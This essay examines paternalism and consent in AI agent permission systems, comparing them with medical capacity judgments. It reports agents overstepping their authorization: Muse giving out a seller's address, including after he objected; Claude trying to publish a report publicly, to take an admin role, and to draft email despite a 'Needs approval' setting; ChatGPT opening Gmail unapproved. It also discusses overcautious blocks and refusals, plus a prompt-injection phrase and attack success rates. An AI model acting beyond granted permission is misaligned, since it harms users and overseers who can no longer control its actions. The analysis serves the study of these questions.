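Asking leaves the decision with her and may tell her something she didn't know, but it can be tiresome. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a ChatGPT user complains of having to confirm every small update to a planning database and asks for standing approvals that users could later withdraw. An agent that kept asking after a clear answer would be like a surgeon who keeps questioning Maude after she has shown she is competent. But a single question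 isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't override anyone's decision.

Blocking the deletion to spare her regret meets all three conditions for paternalism, because it interferes with her choice, without her consent, for her own good. Refusing for the same reason is usually paternalistic too, although a developer could object that declining to help someone is not interfering with her. How much a refusal interferes depends on what else she can do. A programmer can delete the folder herself in seconds, but someone who cannot use a keyboard and relies on the agent to manage her files may have no other way to delete it.

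On one recent account, the refusal could be wrong even if she had an easy alternative. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarises a paper in which the philosopher Jonathan Parry argues that competent people have a right to control how others may use their welfare, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. If Parry is right, a developer needs her permission to treat her welfare as a reason to override her instruction.

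*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), which applies a theory of human well-being to AI systems, suggests that such interference is unjustified if the person is acting on well-informed and considered values, or if the other party could give her the information she needs and let her choose. The second condition is demanding for developers because an agent can nearly always tell its user that a folder she wants deleted has no backup. Mill's bystander, by contrast, grabs the man on the bridge because he cannot warn him. If the user is the only person who could lose by the deletion, a block that she cannot lift after reading the warning is hard to justify.

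When the agent deletes the folder on a vague request to free up space, it commits a different wrong. Its developer thinks she wouldn't mind losing the pictures, not that losing them would be good for her. A surgeon makes a similar mistake if he has consent to operate on one ear but operates on both, presuming the patient's consent to the second operation because most patients would be glad of it.

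Presuming consent is often harmless, and an agent that never did it would have to ask before opening each file. But the presumption is serious when the user would have said no. The agent is unlikely to learn of the objection, because it has already classified the matter as too small to ask about.

Robb's case shows how an agent given one permission can presume another. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, Robb had entered his address as the pickup location. When he asked Muse to handle his Marketplace messages, he chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time", expecting that Muse would still ask him before accepting offers. Muse later told him that it had wrongly treated the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies as permission to put the address in those replies.

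A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. Meta's David Singleton said the company's investigations of similar reports had consistently found that Muse was following instructions and had asked properly. Still, Robb and Meta seem to agree that he gave permission, and they dispute how far it extended. Meta told him it would make the option clearer. Robb also says he later told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it, and that it gave the address to five people. By then he had refused, so Muse was no longer just presuming his consent.

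People may mind an assistant acting entirely by itself more than they mind being steered by it. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) studied how 305 participants responded to AI assistants in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted what the paper calls soft paternalism, but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely by themselves, even when they did not see the action as reducing their autonomy. These reactions do not settle which is worse, but a developer who worries only about blocking too much may miss the behaviour that users dislike most.

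### How far does the medical objection carry over?

Several writers have discussed paternalism in AI systems. *Antagonistic AI* (2024), a paper on deliberately disagreeable AI, describes a latent paternalism in models that assumes "what is good for some is good for all". *Positive Alignment* (2026), which concerns AI designed to help people flourish, asks when such a system may resist what a user says she wants for the sake of her longer-term good, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define that good. Neither paper compares an agent's permission threshold with a standard of decision-making capacity, so the comparison has to rely on analogy.

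Most steps of the medical objection also apply to AI agents. The more harmful the developer or the model rates an action, the clearer the user's authorization must be, and the rating depends partly on values the user may not share. An agent may therefore treat two users with equally vague requests differently because only one of them wants something the developer considers safe.

The last step differs because a user whose request is too vague normally keeps the right to decide and only has to be clearer. The resemblance is closest for actions that no instruction can authorize, but even then the agent does not declare the user unable to decide.

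| | Capacity assessment | Agent's permission check |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the judgment | The patient's mental abilities | The user's authorization |
| When the ranking happens | Usually with a particular patient in view | Largely before the user appears |
| Who falls under it | That patient | Everyone who keeps the default rules |
| Whom an override protects | The patient | The user, other people or the company |
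| What follows | Someone else decides for the patient | The action stops, but the user can often rephrase, change a setting or do it herself |

Many blocks do not interfere with the user's choice. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, Claude had to set up read-only access to billing records and tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode stopped both actions. The users had asked for neither action, so the blocks helped carry out their wishes.

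Other blocks protect third parties, such as colleagues who share a database. A bystander who stops one man from pushing another off a bridge is not a paternalist, even if the first man resents it. Blocks that guard against attackers are not paternalistic either when the instruction came from a web page or an email and not from the user. The strength of this justification varies. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude through planted instructions succeeded in auto mode, but on average only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without the reviewer, so the reviewer had little to prevent. Attackers who design their methods against the newest models may do better. The justification also does not apply if the user has plainly typed the request herself.

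Companies also have a self-interested reason to restrict their products. *Antagonistic AI* argues that corporate models guide users towards choices that protect the company from legal and political criticism, as well as protecting users. A block that serves only the company is not paternalistic, because the company does not impose it for the user's good, but the user may have even more reason to resent it. Similarly, if a hospital kept a patient in bed to avoid a lawsuit, its lack of interest in her welfare would not excuse it.

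When a developer has several reasons for a block, one test for paternalism is whether the developer would keep it if only the user could lose. Developers often wouldn't, in that case, stop an agent from deleting a shared database, so that block is mostly not paternalistic. Stopping an agent from deleting a user's own photographs after she has confirmed can hardly have any purpose other than her good or the company's reputation.

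Users often can't apply this test because they don't learn the agent's reason. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a study of how people control what agents may do, the researchers asked ChatGPT to send an email telling its reader to ignore all previous instructions. Attackers use such phrases to take over AI agents. ChatGPT refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks. It may have been protecting the recipient, whose own agent might read the email, or it may have mistaken the user's words for an attack on itself. A user who knows only that a safety check failed can't tell whose safety was in question, much as a bare finding of incapacity doesn't reveal the doctors' reasons.

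The developer writes the ranking before the user appears, which makes the charge of paternalism weaker in one respect and stronger in another. He cannot respond to a request he finds foolish by raising the threshold, as Saks feared an assessor would. But he also knows nothing about the user's late mother's photographs, and unlike a psychiatrist at the bedside, he cannot ask her what matters to her. *Beneficent Intelligence* says unjustified paternalism can occur when someone designs or buys an AI product to help a person without understanding her goals and values.

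The agent also can't justify overriding a user the way a doctor usually would, by finding that she lacks capacity, and most of its users are presumably capable adults. Blocking a clear and informed instruction purely for the user's sake is hard paternalism, without even a disputed judgment about her abilities to soften it. However, a developer who publishes the rule is more open than a hospital that calls its disagreement with a patient a finding of incapacity. Fogal and Schwan object mainly to the disguise, so they should find this less troubling.

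A fixed rule can be paternalistic even if the model applying it may not care about anyone's good and so perhaps cannot be a paternalist itself, because the paternalism can lie in the reasons of the staff who wrote the rule. When an automated reviewer blocks something that nobody at the company foresaw, it is harder to say whose reason explains the decision. But the company chose to let the reviewer decide such cases, so it should be able to explain what the reviewer is meant to protect.

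Most of these wrongs are also small. A programmer whose command an agent blocks may lose a minute, whereas Mr Collier went to a care home across the city. The wrongs will be more serious if people come to depend on agents to run their homes and finances.

### Is it enough that users can change the settings?

Developers can reply that asking about everything would be worse. People then approve requests without reading them, as Anthropic's testers mostly did, and approval given that way is not meaningful consent. Users who dislike the developer's ranking can also write their own rules or leave the mode, which takes a single keyboard shortcut in the command-line version of Claude Code.

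The point about careless clicks is sound, but protecting people who aren't paying attention is not the same as obtaining their consent. An earlier decision to hand approvals over to the reviewer might count as consent, as when a patient tells her doctor to do whatever he thinks best. One such decision, made carefully, could express a person's wishes better than a hundred careless approvals. With a default, however, people can hand over approvals without making that decision. Anthropic shows a notice in the product to people who have not set a mode, and may ask those who chose another default whether they want to switch. A notice is better than silence, but even Robb, who chose between two buttons, misunderstood what the choice covered.

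Enough programmers change their settings that defaults can't be said to bind nearly all of them. According to Anthropic, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. But the standard mode interrupted people constantly at the time, which gave them a reason to look for the settings.

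Auto mode gives users less reason to examine the reviewer's ranking of harms. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, so the reviewer blocked nothing in the other 90%. A user is even less likely to notice when the reviewer allows something she would have stopped. Most people who accept such a default will probably keep it without having compared its ranking with their own.

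The settings also have limits. If a user has written a rule broad enough to let Claude run any code, auto mode suspends it until she leaves the mode. Anthropic's reason is that such a rule would let commands bypass the reviewer. This is sensible, but it means that her written permission applies only if it isn't too broad. No instruction to Claude can lift a hard deny, such as the one on sending code to an outside address.

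A programmer can run the forbidden command herself, so the block is only a minor inconvenience to her, and a developer might reasonably impose it to prevent a disastrous leak. This defence is weaker for people who don't know how to run a command, because doing it themselves may not be a real alternative. They will encounter the same kind of reviewer as auto mode reaches more of Anthropic's apps.

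### Permissions for each user

Some researchers want a separate policy for each user instead of one policy for everybody. Michael and Roesner illustrate the reason with a product that lets agents send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would obstruct a traveller who books through a small specialist service, and it would not protect someone who never wants to share her passport details.

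One survey covered 21 systems that support user-level policies, nearly all described in research papers from 2024 to 2026. In six, users write their permissions in ordinary language. Five others ask for no rules and predict the policy from the user's request or situation, and another predicts it from a few of the user's past decisions. All 12 reduce the work of setting permissions, but a predicted policy, though specific to one user, is still a guess at that user's priorities. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Only one accounts for users who want to keep their data from the agent's provider, which was a priority for some of the programmers Salerno and colleagues interviewed.

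Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, using accounts and folders created for the study. They granted permissions, gave the agents tasks, and then tried to revoke the permissions.

| Agent | What the user could control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Each permission: always allow, needs approval or blocked | It sometimes acted without asking under "Needs approval" |
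| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Access to folders | An existing session kept its access, and the user could not revoke it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action | It always asked, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing in its remote browser | It opened Gmail without approval |
| Codex | Automated review, on or off for a whole session | The user could not choose it for some tools only |

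The researchers set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, but Claude created a draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A user who selects "Needs approval" has said that she wants to be asked, even though an unsent draft does little harm and she presumably wants any draft she requests. Claude acted on its own estimate of the user's wishes instead of the preference recorded in the setting, and the only setting that would prevent this was blocking the tool entirely.

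Michael and Roesner conclude that these products tend either to burden users with questions or to give them little control, and that constant prompts can create a false appearance of control. They could not examine the companies' internal systems, and the products change quickly. For example, OpenAI's four levels of app permission now offer some of the advance approval that Michael and Roesner could not find in ChatGPT.

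### Do written rules record what users care about?

Written rules come closest to recording the user's own priorities. In Sharma and Grossman's *AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may access, a user can write that the agent may look at her calendar for July. A model translates this into a formal permission, which she can check before it takes effect and correct if she notices, for example, that it covers the whole year.

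Rules become harder to manage as they accumulate. If two permissions in *AC4A* overlap, removing one may not remove the access, because the other still allows it. The user has to keep track of these overlaps herself, and she may believe she has withdrawn access that the agent still has.

The rules also have to fit actions she did not have in mind. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people without a software background set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They mostly chose "ask" and then approved much of the agent's overstepping.

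Of the 31 people the agent asked about a $25 airport lounge pass, 19 said yes, as did 17 of the 23 it asked about reading private messages. Overall, the group with rules stopped about 40% of the overstepping, compared with 60% in a group that approved each action and 54% in a group with an automated reviewer.

Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not require it, even if the person wanted it, so overreach does not necessarily mean that the rules failed these people. Someone on a tiring journey may be glad of a lounge pass. If she understood the offer and accepted it, blocking the purchase for her own good would have been paternalistic, however far the purchase went beyond the task. But participants were not spending real money, and may have agreed to things they would refuse in real life.

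Yan has better evidence on whether rules follow users' priorities. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle various actions. Outcomes matched these preferences about 75% of the time with individual approval and 74% with the automated reviewer, and the group with written rules did not do reliably better than the reviewer. The rules used only four broad categories, so a rule about "spending money" had to cover both a ride to the airport that the user had requested and insurance that she had not. Narrower rules might do better, but they take longer to write.

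Even a perfect rule needs something to decide which actions it covers. In a separate test, a model sorted software tools into the categories. When the researcher simulated "never" rules, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and stopped 4% that it should have let through. The user sets her own priority, but its effect then depends on the model's guess about what a tool does.

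### Can an agent learn permissions from past choices?

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what influences people's permission decisions and used the results to build an assistant that predicts what a user will decide next. Such an assistant could spare the user many questions that she would always answer the same way.

An agent can predict a user's choices accurately and still miss what she cares about most. Suppose a woman who has moved to escape her former husband lets an agent give her address to 20 delivery companies. The agent may conclude that it can share her address freely, and then give it to a stranger who wants to buy a keyboard. It would have been right 20 times out of 21, but the one mistake could matter more to her than the 20 correct predictions. Her choices showed that she was willing to give delivery companies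 her address, but the agent treated them as evidence that she would give it to anyone.

Predictions about a user are based on her past choices, including clicks she made when tired. They also hold her to those choices, much as Roberts's threshold holds the magician to a life plan he may be giving up. Michael and Roesner found two systems that turn a user's decision into a lasting policy and give her no way to prevent or reverse the change. Such a system could treat a single hurried approval as her permanent preference.

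Yan suggests that an agent use a user's past choices to propose a rule instead of applying one. If the user has approved several messages to the same colleague, the agent could ask whether to allow all messages to that colleague, while still checking before it writes to anyone new. The user then decides whether the agent has guessed the pattern correctly. This adds one permission prompt, but unlike most, it would prevent many others.

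### Should users review plans instead?

A user could also approve the agent's plan before it starts, so that she sees how separate steps combine. If Muse had told Robb that it would accept an offer, send the buyer his address and arrange a meeting that night, he could have objected to the combination without judging each reply. Users may also think more about plans than about single requests, since Claude Code's users reject plans much more often.

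A plan lets Robb apply her own priorities only if it mentions the details she cares about. A plan that said only "arrange collection" would leave out the address, which was the part that mattered to her. The agent has to choose which details to include, and will probably leave out those it considers minor. The developer's ranking of harms can therefore still shape the summary, where the user is less likely to notice it than in a list of permissions.

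Agents also change their plans when something goes wrong, as Claude did when it could not upload the report. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a user's boundaries still apply when plans change, and that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user has asked for. An approved plan would then authorize its steps, and the agent would have to ask again before taking a significantly different one. Otherwise, approving a plan would be little better than choosing "Allow Always".

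In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing such designs and tested six permission assistants in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could make users' decisions less tiring, but no design did best in every situation. Because the users were simulated, the results cannot show which design most closely follows a real person's priorities.

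One of their examples suggests that some questions are worth asking no matter how low the developer rates the harm. An agent receives an email asking for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger, and perhaps only the user knows which. A better ranking of harms would not tell the agent who the sender is, so it has to ask the user or guess.

Salerno and colleagues found that people also care whether they can find out afterwards what the agent did, which is most useful if they can still undo it. Yan proposes a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo them later. A user who was paying attention could then correct the agent's wrong guesses according to her own priorities. This would not help with information that has already reached someone else, such as Robb's address once the buyer had it. Ebrahim Bagheri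 of the University of Toronto told Sataua that users can withdraw an agent's access to their data but cannot take back what it has already seen.
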